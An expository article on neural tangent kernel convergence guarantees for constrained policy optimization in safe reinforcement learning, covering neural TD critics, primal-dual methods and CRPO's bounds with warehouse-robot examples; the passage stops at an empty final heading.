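# Neural tangent kernel guarantees for constrained policy optimization, and whether they apply to deep safe reinforcement learning

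## Constrained policies and networks that stay near their starting weights

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent learns from experience which actions bring it the most reward. Safe RL also requires the agent to keep some measure of harm, called the cost, below a set level. The agent's behaviour and its forecasts of reward and cost now usually come from neural networks, whose training is hard to analyse mathematically. Theorists have nevertheless proved that certain safe-RL algorithms with neural networks find a near-optimal policy and keep the expected cost close to its limit. The proofs rely on neural tangent kernel (NTK) theory, which describes very wide networks whose weights barely move from their random starting values. Such networks behave almost like linear models, which mathematicians understand well.

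### The constrained decision problem

Take a warehouse robot. At each time step t it is in some state s_t (its position, its speed, what its sensors register), it picks an action a_t, and chance determines the next state, with probabilities that depend only on the present state and action. The robot earns a reward r between 0 and 1 for speed. It incurs a cost c of 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Add a limit d on expected cost and the result is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which the task is to

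maximize J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

Here J_r and J_c are the expected reward and the expected cost of driving according to π. There are two common ways to add them up over time. The discounted version, which Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, use, is

J_u(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t u(s_t, a_t) ], with u standing for r or c,

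where the discount factor γ lies below 1. With γ = 0.99, a collision a hundred steps ahead counts for about 0.37 of a collision now, and no policy can collect a total above 1/(1 − γ) = 100. The average-reward version divides the undiscounted sum by the number of steps and lets that number grow without end. It suits a robot whose shift has no natural finish. A limit of d = 0.01 then permits one collision per hundred steps in the long run. Naskar and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hierarchical Multilevel Monte Carlo for Order-Optimal Neural Actor-Critic in Average-Reward CMDPs*, work with this version. Both papers write the constraint the other way up, as a quantity that must stay above a floor; a change of sign turns one form into the other.

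The limit applies to an expectation, so individual runs can exceed it. For example, a robot that has no collisions in nine runs and ten in the tenth averages one per run, which meets a limit of one expected collision per run.

### Actor, critic and the price of a collision

Most of these algorithms use two models, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy π_θ, with adjustable weights θ. The critic estimates Q_u(s, a), the future reward or cost if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Updating the actor depends more on how actions compare than on their totals, so the algorithm computes the advantage, which is Q_u(s, a) minus the average of Q_u over the actions the policy might have taken in that state. A positive cost advantage means that an action leads to more collisions than the robot's usual choice in that state.

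Critics typically learn by temporal-difference (TD) learning, which corrects each prediction using the next one. Suppose the cost critic predicts 2.0 discounted collisions from the robot's current state. The robot then moves without a collision, and the critic predicts 1.5 from the new state. The first prediction should have been nearer to 0 + 0.99 × 1.5 = 1.485, so the training step lowers it. The gap of −0.515 is the TD error. In the average-reward version, there is no discount, and the target subtracts the long-run average cost instead. The robot can learn this way without waiting for a run to end. But the target also comes from the critic, so a bad prediction in one state can make predictions in other states worse, which makes convergence hard to prove.

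With advantages in hand, the actor can improve by gradient ascent. Plain gradient ascent measures the size of a step in weights, which is an awkward unit: one weight change of a given length may leave the robot's driving as it was, while another of the same length turns a cautious driver into a reckless one. The natural policy gradient (NPG) multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix,

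F(θ) = E[ ∇ln π_θ(a|s) ∇ln π_θ(a|s)ᵀ ],

which records how strongly the action probabilities respond to each small change of weights. Step size then measures change in behaviour. Nobody needs to invert the matrix explicitly. Naskar and Aggarwal find the update direction by gradient descent on a quadratic objective, and this amounts to fitting the advantage as well as possible by a linear function of the gradients ∇ln π_θ.

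The constraint enters through a price. A primal-dual method trains the actor on the combined objective

L(θ, λ) = J_r(θ) − λ (J_c(θ) − d),

and after each actor update it changes the dual variable λ by a small multiple of J_c(θ) − d, never letting it fall below zero. If the robot collides too often, λ rises and each collision weighs more heavily in the next update. If the robot is well inside the limit, λ falls and speed counts for more.

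Ding and colleagues bound the optimal penalty per collision (the Lagrange multiplier) under the Slater condition, which assumes that some policy meets the constraint with room to spare. Suppose the limit is 5 discounted collisions and a robot that crawls has only 1, which leaves a slack of 4. If crawling earns a reward of 20 and the best policy within the limit earns 60, the optimal penalty is at most (60 − 20)/4 = 10 units of reward per collision. The same condition gives strong duality, which means that at the optimal penalty, the maximum of the combined objective over all policies equals the best reward obtainable within the limit. The robot can still exceed the limit during training, because the penalty rises only after the estimates show too many collisions. The theorems therefore bound the violation averaged over training.

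This approach already has a convergence proof for small problems. Ding and colleagues show that when the policy has separate parameters for each state-action pair and exact gradients are available, the averaged optimality gap and the averaged constraint violation both shrink in proportion to 1/√T after T updates. A real robot has far too many states for separate parameters, so a neural network has to generalize across them. The critic's errors then affect every actor update, so a guarantee for the robot requires a guarantee for the critic's training, which is a non-convex problem.

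### The linearized network and its kernel

The way round this difficulty is to replace the network by its tangent. Write f(x; θ) for the output of a network on input x, where θ now stands for the weights of any network, a critic included, and θ₀ for their random starting values. The linearized network is the first-order Taylor expansion around the start:

f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

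The gradient is with respect to the weights θ. This model is linear in θ but still nonlinear in x, a distinction stressed by Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*. In effect, it is linear regression on many features, the entries of ∇f(x; θ₀). The random initialization fixes these features, and training changes only their coefficients.

The neural tangent kernel is the inner product of two such gradients:

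K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ)·∇f(x′; θ).

The kernel K(x, x′) measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's output at another. Suppose the network's output at x′ is too high by e. A gradient descent step of size η on half the squared error changes the weights by −η e ∇f(x′; θ), which changes the output at x by −η e K(x, x′) to first order. If x′ is a near miss at a shelf corner, the kernel determines how much training on x′ changes the predicted collisions in an open aisle.

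*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced the kernel and proved the two infinite-width results that made it useful. In a network of finite width (the number of neurons in a hidden layer, written m from here on), the kernel is random at initialization and changes during training. As the widths grow to infinity, the kernel at initialization converges to a deterministic function that depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the starting weights, and it stays fixed during training. Training on squared error then follows a linear differential equation, which can be solved analytically even though the original problem is non-convex. The error decays exponentially along each principal component of the kernel, fastest along those with the largest eigenvalues.

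Their theorem covers squared error and any other training signal whose accumulated size stays bounded as the network's width grows, even one that depends on another network. But it assumes a fixed, finite set of inputs, and a robot's inputs change whenever its policy does.

### Why width permits small movement

A small example makes the mechanism visible. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, work through a two-layer network with a single number x as input:

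f(x; w) = (1/√m) Σᵢ vᵢ σ(wᵢ x).

The starting weights wᵢ are drawn at random from a standard normal distribution, the output signs vᵢ are +1 or −1 and stay fixed during training, and σ is a smooth activation such as tanh. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and the weights move a total Euclidean distance R = 10 during training. With m = 10,000 neurons, the root-mean-square movement per neuron is R/√m = 10/100 = 0.1, which is small compared with a typical starting weight of about 1.

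The output can still change a great deal. If every neuron moves by 0.1 in the direction that raises the output, the 10,000 contributions add up to as much as 1,000. The factor 1/√m divides that by 100, which leaves 10, or R itself. The exact figure is somewhat lower because the slope of tanh is below 1 nearly everywhere. The linearized network includes all of this change but omits the effect of σ's curvature, which depends on the squares of the movements. Those squares sum to R² = 100 at any width, so after dividing by √m, the omitted part is at most R²/(2√m) = 0.5.

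| Width m | Root-mean-square movement per neuron | Largest first-order change in output | Largest error of the linearized network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.05 |

At width 100, the error bound is half as large as the change that the linear approximation is supposed to describe, so one can no longer assume linearity. The bound also grows with the square of R, so a network whose weights must move twice as far needs sixteen times the width to keep the same bound.

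The individual weights therefore barely move, but Liu and colleagues point out that the total distance they travel cannot shrink as the network widens. To remove an initial error of size e, the weights must travel at least e divided by the largest gradient norm possible along the way, and that norm does not grow with width. They extend the calculation to deep fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with a linear output layer. Within any fixed radius of the starting weights, the second derivative of such a network shrinks roughly as 1/√m, where m is the width of its narrowest hidden layer.

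### Output scaling, lazy training and feature learning

The factor in front of the sum matters as much as the width. If the factor in the example is 1/m instead of 1/√m, and each of the 10,000 neurons again moves by 0.1, the output changes by at most 0.1. To change the output by 1, the neurons must move by about 1 each, which is as large as their starting size, and the tangent at the starting weights then approximates the network poorly.

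Chizat and colleagues made this dependence on scale their main point. They call training lazy when the network and its linearization follow nearly the same path until the algorithm stops. This happens when the initial error times the size of the second derivative, divided by the square of the size of the first, is small. For two-layer networks with output factor α(m), under mild conditions on the initialization, this ratio is at most of order 1/√m + 1/(m α(m)). With α = 1/√m, both terms vanish as the network widens. With α = 1/m, the second term stays at 1, and the network approaches a different, non-linear limit known as the mean-field limit.

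A narrow network can also be lazy if its output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large constant. Liu and colleagues object that this poorly explains the networks Jacot and colleagues studied, whose initial output is not zero. Multiplying the output is equivalent to shrinking the targets towards zero, which makes the first factor in the ratio small, whereas width makes the second derivative small. Liu and colleagues dispute the explanation for near-linearity in wide networks, but both papers agree that 1/√m scaling produces it.

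The alternative to lazy training is feature learning, in which the hidden layers change to suit the task. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, define it by comparing the last hidden layer's activations on the same input before and after training. The network learns features if the typical change per neuron stays above some fixed size as the width m goes to infinity. This change shrinks as 1/√m under NTK scaling, but it does not shrink under mean-field scaling or under the maximal update parametrization, which they introduced for deep networks. They also proved, for a broad family of scalings, that if training neither diverges nor leaves the network's output unchanged in the infinite-width limit, the network either learns features or follows a constant kernel, but not both. The proof covers tanh and a smooth approximation of ReLU, and it fails for some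 purely linear networks.

Without feature learning, a robot's network can have a hidden neuron that responds to a person stepping out from behind a shelf only if that neuron already exists in the random initialization, which is very unlikely. A forum post, *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can’t Learn Features*, makes the same argument with a car detector. A commenter objected that combinations of many neurons might change even where single neurons do not. The original poster agreed that some combinations do, notably the one that produces the output, and revised the claim that lazy networks transfer nothing between tasks to say that they transfer as little as possible.

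Lazy training can greatly reduce accuracy in practice. Chizat and colleagues trained two standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, once normally and once with their outputs multiplied by ten million, which forced them to be lazy. Test accuracy fell from 89.7% to 61.7% for a widened VGG-11 network and from 91.0% to 56.7% for a widened ResNet. Slow optimization explains part of the drop, since the lazy networks reached only 61.0% and 55.0% accuracy on their own training images. Other methods with fixed features reached over 80% test accuracy. The experiment is therefore better evidence that good image classifiers are not lazy than that fixed-feature models must perform this badly.

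### Width, small movement and a constant kernel

Width, small weight movement and a constant kernel are different properties. A wide network with 1/m output scaling learns features, so width does not imply the other two. Liu and colleagues note that the kernel is exactly constant only for a model that is linear in its weights. Such a model can be any size, and its weights can move any distance.

A network's weights can stay near their starting values while its kernel changes, and this case is the most relevant to actors. Liu and colleagues take a wide network with a constant kernel and pass its output through one more non-linear function. The weights and their movements stay the same, but the new kernel is the old one times the squared slope of the added function, which changes with the output. Suppose the robot brakes with a probability given by the logistic function of the network's output.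 As training raises that probability from 0.50 to 0.88, the kernel of the probability falls to less than a fifth of its starting value, however wide the network. A proof can still linearize the input to the logistic function, but not the policy itself. A narrow layer in the middle of an otherwise wide network also generally destroys near-linearity, even if that layer has no activation function.

Ordinary networks do not clearly belong to either regime. Yang and Hu show that the default scaling in PyTorch, a widely used software library, leads to a constant kernel at infinite width, provided the learning rate shrinks fast enough to keep training stable. They add that finite-width networks with the same scaling do learn features. We therefore cannot tell from the infinite-width result alone how a robot's critic with a few hundred neurons per layer trains.

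The convergence proofs keep the network near its starting weights by design. Naskar and Aggarwal, for instance, return the critic's weights to a ball around their starting values after every update, so that the linearized network remains a good description. An engineer who trains a robot with a standard optimizer usually imposes no such limit, and the network may do well precisely because its features change. Whether guarantees for lazy critics, whose features barely change, can support any claim about agents that learn features depends on how the proofs use the ball, how large their error terms are at realistic widths, and how far the weights and kernels of real agents move.

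## How a near-initialization critic is proved to converge

The theorems for constrained policy optimization use an analysis of the critic from work on unconstrained RL. That work compares TD learning on a neural network with TD learning on the linearized network. The linearized version converges if the training data come from the policy being evaluated.

### Why TD converges with linear features

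A TD update is a semi-gradient step because it treats the target as fixed, even though the target depends on the same weights. It does not follow the gradient of any objective function, so the usual argument that gradient descent keeps lowering its objective does not apply.

Suppose the robot alternates between an aisle and a loading bay and never collides, so the correct prediction is 0 in both places. The critic has a single weight w, and predicts w in the aisle and 2w in the bay. If it trains only on steps out of the aisle, the target is 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w, which is further from 0 than w. Each update therefore enlarges w, which enlarges the next target, and w grows without limit. If the critic trains equally on steps out of both places, with step size η, each aisle update enlarges w by 0.98ηw, but each bay update shrinks it by 2η × (2w − 0.99w) = 2.02ηw, so w falls to 0.

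On-policy sampling, which draws states as often as the policy visits them, has this effect for every linear critic. Let θ* be the weights at which the average linear update comes to rest, and let Δ(x) be the difference between the predictions of θ and θ* for a state-action pair x, with x′ as the next pair. The inner product of the average update direction with θ* − θ is at least

E[Δ(x)²] − γ E[Δ(x)Δ(x′)] ≥ (1 − γ) E[Δ(x)²].

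Under on-policy sampling, x and x′ have the same distribution, so the average of Δ(x)Δ(x′) cannot exceed the average of Δ(x)². The update therefore always points partly towards θ*. Training only on the aisle breaks this inequality because Δ is then always twice as large at x′ as at x.

On-policy sampling does not guarantee convergence for a nonlinear network. The calculation assumes that the gradient multiplied by θ − θ* equals Δ(x), the true difference in predictions. But a network's gradient changes as the weights move, so the product can differ from Δ(x), even in sign, and the update can then push the weights away from the solution. *Neural Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning Provably Converge to Global Optima* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2019) cites examples of divergence going back to the 1990s and proves that a sufficiently wide network avoids divergence if its weights stay in a ball.

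### Neural TD, step by step

The network in their main theorem has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, each of which outputs its input if positive and 0 otherwise:

Q(x; θ) = (1/√m) Σᵢ vᵢ max(0, wᵢ·x).

The vector x encodes a state and an action and has length 1. The algorithm, neural TD, works as follows for a cost critic.

1. Draw the hidden weights wᵢ from a normal distribution with variance 1/d, where d is the number of inputs, and store them as θ₀. Draw each output sign vᵢ from +1 and −1, and never train it.
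2. Sample a step from x to x′ under the policy, with its cost c, and compute the TD error δ = c + γQ(x′; θ) − Q(x; θ).
3. Change the weights to θ + ηδ∇Q(x; θ).
4. If the new weights lie further than R from θ₀, pull them straight back to the edge of the ball.
5. After T steps, return the network whose weights are the average of those visited.

The main proof assumes that the sampled steps are independent. One appendix extends the proof to consecutive steps of a single run, and another extends it to deeper networks.

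For a given input, each neuron in a ReLU network is either on or off, and the linearized network keeps these settings as they were at θ₀. For example, suppose a network with two inputs and four neurons has starting weights (1, 0.5), (−0.5, 1), (0.8, −1) and (−1, −0.3), with output signs +, +, − and −. The input for an aisle is x = (1, 0), which turns on neurons 1 and 3. The input for a blind corner is x′ = (0.6, 0.8), which turns on neurons 1 and 2. The starting predictions are (1 − 0.8)/2 = 0.1 for the aisle and (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75 for the corner.

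Each input has eight gradient features, two per neuron. For an active neuron, the two features are the input's coordinates multiplied by half the neuron's sign, and for an inactive neuron they are both zero. The kernel is therefore 0.5 between either input and itself, but only 0.15 between the two inputs, because they share one active neuron.

Suppose the robot now alternates between the aisle and the corner, scraping a shelf at every corner, with γ = 0.5 to keep the numbers small. The true discounted costs are 2/3 in the aisle and 4/3 at the corner. A step out of the aisle has a TD error of 0.5 × 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.275. With η = 0.4, the update raises the aisle prediction by 0.4 × 0.275 × 0.5 = 0.055 and the corner prediction by 0.4 × 0.275 × 0.15 = 0.0165. The real network's predictions and the linearized network's change by the same amounts because no neuron has switched.

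The linearized model is now a linear regression with eight coefficients, except that its targets include its own predictions. The nearest weights that fit both true costs are 1.01 from the initial weights. No neuron switches for either input on the straight path there, so the real network also fits both costs at those weights. With R = 0.5, neither model could reach them. The two models would give different predictions at the corner only after a neuron switched there. Neuron 3 is the closest to switching. Its input at the corner is −0.32, and its weights would have to move by at least 0.32.

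### Bounding the gap between the two networks

Switching is rare in a wide network because a typical neuron moves by at most R/√m, as in the earlier two-layer example. Only neurons that started within about that distance of their threshold can have switched, and their share of the layer is proportional to R/√m. Cai and colleagues bound the squared gap between the two networks by 4R² times this share, so the average squared gap is of order R³/√m.

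With four inputs, R = 1 and all neurons moving equally, at most about 1.6% of 10,000 neurons can have switched for a given input, and the squared gap is at most 0.064. With a million neurons, these bounds fall to 0.16% and 0.0064. This step of the proof assumes that the policy's inputs do not cluster on any plane through the origin, because a neuron aligned with such a plane would switch for many inputs at once.

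The proof then tracks the squared distance between θ and θ*, where θ* is now the resting point of the linearized critic inside the ball. Each update reduces this distance in proportion to (1 − γ)E[Δ(x)²], but the difference between the real and linearized updates and the noise from using a single sample can offset part of the reduction. Since the squared distance starts at no more than R² and cannot fall below zero, the reductions can total at most R² plus the amount added by the two errors. The average of E[Δ(x)²] over T steps must therefore be small.

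### Three sources of error

The final bound of Cai and colleagues on the critic's mean squared error, measured against the true value function, is

32(R² + σ_g²)/((1 − γ)²√T) + O(R³m^(−1/2) + R^(5/2)m^(−1/4)) + 2ε_app/(1 − γ)².

The first term is the optimization error, where σ_g² bounds the variance of a single-sample update and is of order R². More training reduces this error, but slowly, because the step size has to shrink as 1/√T to average out the noise. With exact average updates, the error would fall as 1/T. At γ = 0.99, the factor 32/(1 − γ)² is 320,000.

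The linearization error falls as the network width m grows. The part that shrinks more slowly, m^(−1/4), comes from the difference between the real and the linearized update, which enters the distance calculation unsquared. Cutting this part to a tenth requires a network 10,000 times as wide.

The third term, the critic approximation error ε_app, remains no matter how long the critic trains or how wide the network is. It is the mean squared error of the best fit the linearized network can achieve inside the ball. As m grows, the set of reachable functions approaches the random starting function plus every function whose norm under the kernel is at most R. Adding neurons brings the network closer to this limit but doesn't extend it. Increasing R does, but also raises the other two terms. Because a TD critic learns from its own predictions, the bound multiplies ε_app by 2/(1 − γ)², or 20,000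 at γ = 0.99. If the best fit has a root-mean-square error of 0.01 collisions, the bound allows the trained critic an error of about 1.4 collisions.

Many later theorems assume that the true value function lies in the reachable set, which makes ε_app zero, but this assumption may not hold for real cost functions. The bound is an average over random initializations, whereas the analysis of the constrained algorithm CRPO relies on a version that holds with high probability for a single initialization.

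### What the projection does

The linearized network describes the real one only if the weights stay near θ₀, and projecting them onto the ball ensures that they do. Without projection, the argument would be circular, because the natural way to show that the weights stay near θ₀ is to show that training converges, and that proof relies on the linearization. Projection also limits the noise, since predictions inside the ball are bounded, and it never increases the distance to θ*, because θ* is in the ball and the ball is convex.

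In a real training run, an engineer would have to store the starting weights, choose R, and scale the total weight change back to R whenever it exceeded R. If R is so large that this never happens, the algorithm is ordinary TD with averaged weights, and the theorem still applies, but with large error terms. If R is small, the projection limits what the critic can express. The network's gradient has length at most 1, so no prediction can move by more than R from its random starting value, which is typically below 1. A state with a discounted cost of 100 therefore needs an R of nearly 100, which makes R^(5/2) about 100,000. Scaling down the costs reduces the R required, but the critic must then distinguish proportionally smaller numbers.

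### From an accurate critic to a good policy

Cai and colleagues prove a similar bound for Q-learning, which obtains a policy by estimating the value of the best available action from data collected by an exploratory policy. Because the action at x′ is greedy, x′ has a different distribution from x, so the inequality behind TD's convergence no longer follows from the sampling. They instead assume a replacement, an assumption they call strong.

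Actor-critic methods avoid this by evaluating one policy at a time. In *Neural Proximal/Trust Region Policy Optimization Attains Globally Optimal Policy*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2019) analysed a variant of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that penalizes large changes in the policy's action probabilities. In each of K rounds, neural TD first trains a critic for the current policy. The ideal next policy is the current one with each action's probability multiplied by exp(Q(s, a)/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1, where β sets the strength of the penalty. A second network, with its own projection ball, is trained by regression to approximate that ideal policy.

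TD makes the critic accurate on the states that the current policy visits, but progress towards the optimal policy depends on its accuracy on the states that the optimal policy visits. If the best route runs through a narrow passage that the robot rarely enters, the critic can have a small average error and still be badly wrong there. Liu, Cai and colleagues measure the mismatch between the states the two policies visit by a density ratio, and multiply the critic's error by it in the policy bound. Every round adds its own error, so the errors must be small enough for their sum to stay bounded.

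Under these conditions, and assuming ε_app is zero for every policy, the best of the K policies is within order 1/√K of the optimum. The required critic width grows as K², the actor width as K⁶ and the number of training steps per round as K³. The analysis gives the actor and critic the same width, so both must meet the actor's larger requirement. For a fixed mismatch, halving the bound therefore takes four times as many rounds and networks 4,096 times as wide.

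These width requirements appear too low. The lemma that carries the errors into the policy bound is stated with mean squared errors, but it should use their square roots. If the critic's error halves everywhere, its effect on the policy's log-probabilities also halves, while its mean squared error falls to a quarter. With this correction, the widths have to grow as K⁴ for the critic and K¹² for the actor, but the 1/√K rate does not change.

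A companion paper, *Neural Policy Gradient Methods* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2019), analyzes the natural policy gradient, which most constrained algorithms use. It proves that with two-layer networks and independent samples, this method converges to a globally optimal policy at a sublinear rate, meaning that the error falls more slowly than exponentially. It also proves that the plain policy gradient converges sublinearly to a stationary point, which is globally optimal under further regularity conditions. Both results depend on giving the actor and the critic the same architecture and the same random starting weights. In the near-initialization regime, the two networks then have the same gradient features, so the actor can represent the improvement direction computed from the critic. A constrained algorithm needs this match for the cost critic as well as the reward critic.

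### Later critic bounds

Xu and Gu (2020) extended the analysis to ReLU networks of any depth, but the width term in their bound shrinks more slowly as the network widens. *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* (2026) gives their bound on the squared error as order K^(−1/2) + m^(−1/6) plus projection error, where K is now the number of updates. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) describes the same theorem as a proof that deep Q-learning finds the optimal policy at a rate of 1/√T if the network is wide enough. This omits the projection error, which extra width does not remove.

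Two later papers improve the dependence on width by replacing ReLU with smooth activations: *On the Performance of Temporal Difference Learning With Neural Networks* (Tian, Paschalidis and Olshevsky, 2023) and *An Improved Finite-time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (Ke, Wen and Zhang, 2024). The second paper compares what each analysis requires to bring the mean squared error within ε of the level set by the approximation error, ignoring constants and logarithms.

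| Analysis | Layers | Activation | Width | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | 2 | ReLU | 1/ε⁴ | 1/ε² |
| Xu and Gu | any number | ReLU | 1/ε⁶ | 1/ε² |
| Tian and colleagues | any number | smooth | 1/ε² | 1/ε² |
| Ke and colleagues | any number | smooth | 1/ε² | 1/ε |

For ε = 0.1, the widths in the table are 10,000, 1,000,000, 100 and 100, each multiplied by an unknown constant. Smooth activations help because their networks' gradients change gradually, whereas a ReLU neuron's gradient jumps when the neuron switches on or off.

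Tian and colleagues keep the projection, but the radius of their ball stays fixed as the network widens. They say Xu and Gu had to shrink the ball as 1/√m, and in their simulations a fixed radius performed significantly better. They also compare the trained critic with the best actual network in the ball, whereas earlier proofs used the best linearized one. Their proof relies mainly on a different measure of error. Cai and colleagues replaced E[Δ(x)²] − γE[Δ(x)Δ(x′)] with the smaller quantity (1 − γ)E[Δ(x)²], but Tian and colleagues keep the whole expression, which also penalizes errors that differ between successive states.

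They note that their argument does not imply that the network stays close to its initialization, since the total distance can reach the full radius. The result still belongs to the near-initialization regime, because the typical movement per neuron shrinks as 1/√m and the proof uses the near-linearity that Liu, Zhu and Belkin established for fixed balls. The approximation term is also weaker than it looks. If the best network in the ball is within 0.01 of the true value everywhere, the bound on the mean squared error is of order 0.01, which allows a typical error of order 0.1.

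The gain in samples that Ke and colleagues report comes from ignoring directions in weight space that don't change any prediction on the states the policy visits. In the remaining directions, the distance to the solution shrinks fast enough for the optimization error to fall as 1/T, up to logarithmic factors. The speed depends on λ₀, the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the average outer product of the gradient features. They assume that λ₀ stays above a fixed level as the network widens, and justify this for finite problems whose state-action pairs have distinguishable encodings. But with n pairs, λ₀ is at most of order 1/n, because the eigenvalues have a bounded sum. Since the optimization error contains 1/(λ₀²T), training has to run for at least the order of n² steps before the faster rate gives a useful bound. Their algorithm also includes a projection step.

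Convergence proofs for linear critics no longer need projection. *A Robust Õ(1/√T) Rate for Unprojected TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) gives a finite-time bound for TD without it. The bound does not carry over directly to neural networks, because their features change as the weights change. *Finite Sample Analysis of Linear Temporal Difference Learning with Arbitrary Features* (2025) removes another restriction by allowing features to be redundant, as the gradient features of a very wide network often are. It lists extending the result to neural tangent kernels as possible future work.

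Other work studies what TD can gain when the features change. Mean-field analyses do this with the other output scaling. *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* proves finite-sample guarantees for ReLU critics that learn features in multi-stage tasks. An imperfect value estimate for later stages can produce useful features at earlier stages that carry no reward. The trained critic then has a strictly lower prediction error than one whose output layer alone is trained on the same data and targets.

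## Switching between reward and cost: the CRPO guarantee

With an accurate critic for each cost, an algorithm can check whether the current policy is within its limits. It can then improve the reward while every cost is acceptable, and otherwise reduce a cost that is too high. *CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2021) introduced constraint-rectified policy optimization, which follows this rule, and proved that a neural-network version finds a near-optimal policy that nearly satisfies the cost limits. The algorithm has no dual variable, so it does not set an explicit penalty per collision.

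### The rule and five iterations of it

Let J_i be the expected discounted cost of type i, d_i its limit, and η a tolerance the user sets in advance. CRPO starts with an empty set N₀ and repeats, T times, the first three steps below.

1. Train a critic for the reward and one for each cost under the current policy, and estimate every J_i from them.
2. If every estimate is at most d_i + η, add the current policy to N₀ and take one policy step that raises the reward.
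3. Otherwise, pick one cost whose estimate exceeds d_i + η and take one policy step that lowers it.
4. After the last iteration, output a policy drawn at random from N₀, with equal chances for all members.

Suppose the warehouse robot is limited to 5 discounted collisions and 2 discounted fire-exit blockages, and η is 0.5. The algorithm then acts on a constraint only when it estimates more than 5.5 collisions or 2.5 blockages. Five iterations might go as follows.

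| Iteration | Reward | Collisions | Blocked exits | Step taken | Policy joins N₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 3.0 | 1.0 | raise reward | yes |
| 1 | 52 | 5.2 | 1.8 | raise reward | yes |
| 2 | 61 | 6.4 | 2.7 | lower collisions | no |
| 3 | 56 | 5.1 | 2.6 | lower blocked exits | no |
| 4 | 54 | 5.4 | 2.1 | raise reward | yes |

In iteration 2 both costs are too high, and the algorithm randomly chooses to reduce collisions. In iteration 3 it reduces blocked exits, and collisions rise from 5.1 to 5.4 because each step targets only one cost. N₀ ends up with the policies from iterations 0, 1 and 4. Their average reward is 48.7, and they average 4.5 collisions and 1.6 blocked exits, with both costs within their limits. But two of the three policies exceed the limit of 5 collisions, so the random draw picks one of those two with probability 2/3.

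In their conference slides, Xu and colleagues describe primal-dual methods as slow to converge and sensitive to their settings, and give CRPO's immediate response to a violation as its main advantage. In a primal-dual method, the multiplier λ stays high for a while after the collisions have stopped, whereas CRPO returns to improving the reward as soon as the estimates allow it. However, a cost step ignores the reward completely, so it can give up more reward than the constraint requires. The user also still has to choose η, in place of the step size for λ.

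### The neural version

The theorem for neural networks uses the two-layer ReLU network from the analysis of neural TD. The actor is a softmax policy built on such a network:

π(a|s) is proportional to exp(τ f(s, a; W)),

where W stands for the actor's hidden weights and τ for a number that Xu and colleagues call the temperature. It works the opposite way from a temperature in physics, because a larger τ makes the policy less random. If the network's output is 0.5 for braking and −0.5 for turning, the robot brakes with probability 0.73 at τ = 1 and 0.99995 at τ = 10. The policy can therefore become almost deterministic while the weights stay inside a small ball.

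Each critic has the same network shape and starting weights as the actor. Projected neural TD trains it on independent samples from the current policy. The algorithm estimates each cost's total by averaging that critic's predictions over a batch of starting states and actions.

The policy step is a natural policy gradient step, which the algorithm finds by regression. For a reward step, let Q̄ be the trained reward critic. The algorithm looks for the vector Δ inside the ball that makes ∇f(s, a; W)·Δ as close as possible to Q̄(s, a) on average. It then raises the temperature to τ′ = τ + α, where α is the step size, and sets the new weights W′ so that

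τ′W′ = τW + αΔ.

The new weights are a weighted average of the old weights and Δ. Both lie in the ball, which is convex, so the new weights stay in it without a separate projection. For a cost step, the regression can fit the negative of the cost critic, and the same argument applies.

As long as no neuron switches on or off, this update multiplies the probability of each action by exp(αQ̄(s, a)) before rescaling, much like the ideal update in the PPO analysis. This is because a ReLU network's output equals its gradient multiplied by its weights, f(s, a; W) = ∇f(s, a; W)·W, since doubling all the hidden weights doubles the output. The exponent therefore changes from τf to τf + αQ̄. As in the work of Wang, Cai and colleagues, the shared starting weights ensure that, for each critic, some Δ in the ball can nearly reproduce it.

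If τ starts at zero, the exponent after many steps is roughly α times the difference between the sum of the reward critics from reward steps and the sum of the cost critics from cost steps. The ratio of cost steps to reward steps therefore acts as the weight on cost. If CRPO takes one cost step for every four reward steps, a collision counts as a loss of about a quarter of a unit of reward. If a collision should count as 10 units, CRPO has to take about ten cost steps for every reward step, and N₀ then contains about one policy in eleven.

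### The two bounds

Lemma 1 covers the critic. After K steps of neural TD, with probability at least 1 − δ, its mean squared error on the states the policy visits is at most of order

1/((1 − γ)²√K) + 1/((1 − γ)³m^(1/4)),

up to logarithms. The two terms correspond to the optimization and linearization errors in the bound of Cai, Yang and colleagues. The theorem assumes that their third term, the critic approximation error, is zero.

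CRPO needs a bound that holds with high probability because a bound on the average still allows a few very bad critics, and a single bad cost critic can make the algorithm take the wrong kind of step or put an unsafe policy into N₀. With the lemma, the proof can add up the probabilities of a bad critic over all T iterations and keep the total small, which adds only a logarithmic factor.

Theorem 2 then states that, with step size α of order 1/√T and enough critic training in each iteration, the output policy satisfies two bounds with high probability. Its expected reward falls short of the optimum, and each expected cost exceeds its limit, by at most order

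1/((1 − γ)√T) + 1/((1 − γ)^2.5 m^(1/8)),

again up to logarithms. The expectation is over the random draw from N₀. More iterations reduce the first term and a wider network reduces the second, but halving the second takes 256 times as many neurons.

The abstract of *CRPO* (2021) gives a 1/√T rate for both the reward and the constraints but omits the width term. The slides include an extra term, ε_approx, for function approximation. In Theorem 2, this term vanishes as the network widens only because the theorem assumes zero critic approximation error.

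### Why switching is enough

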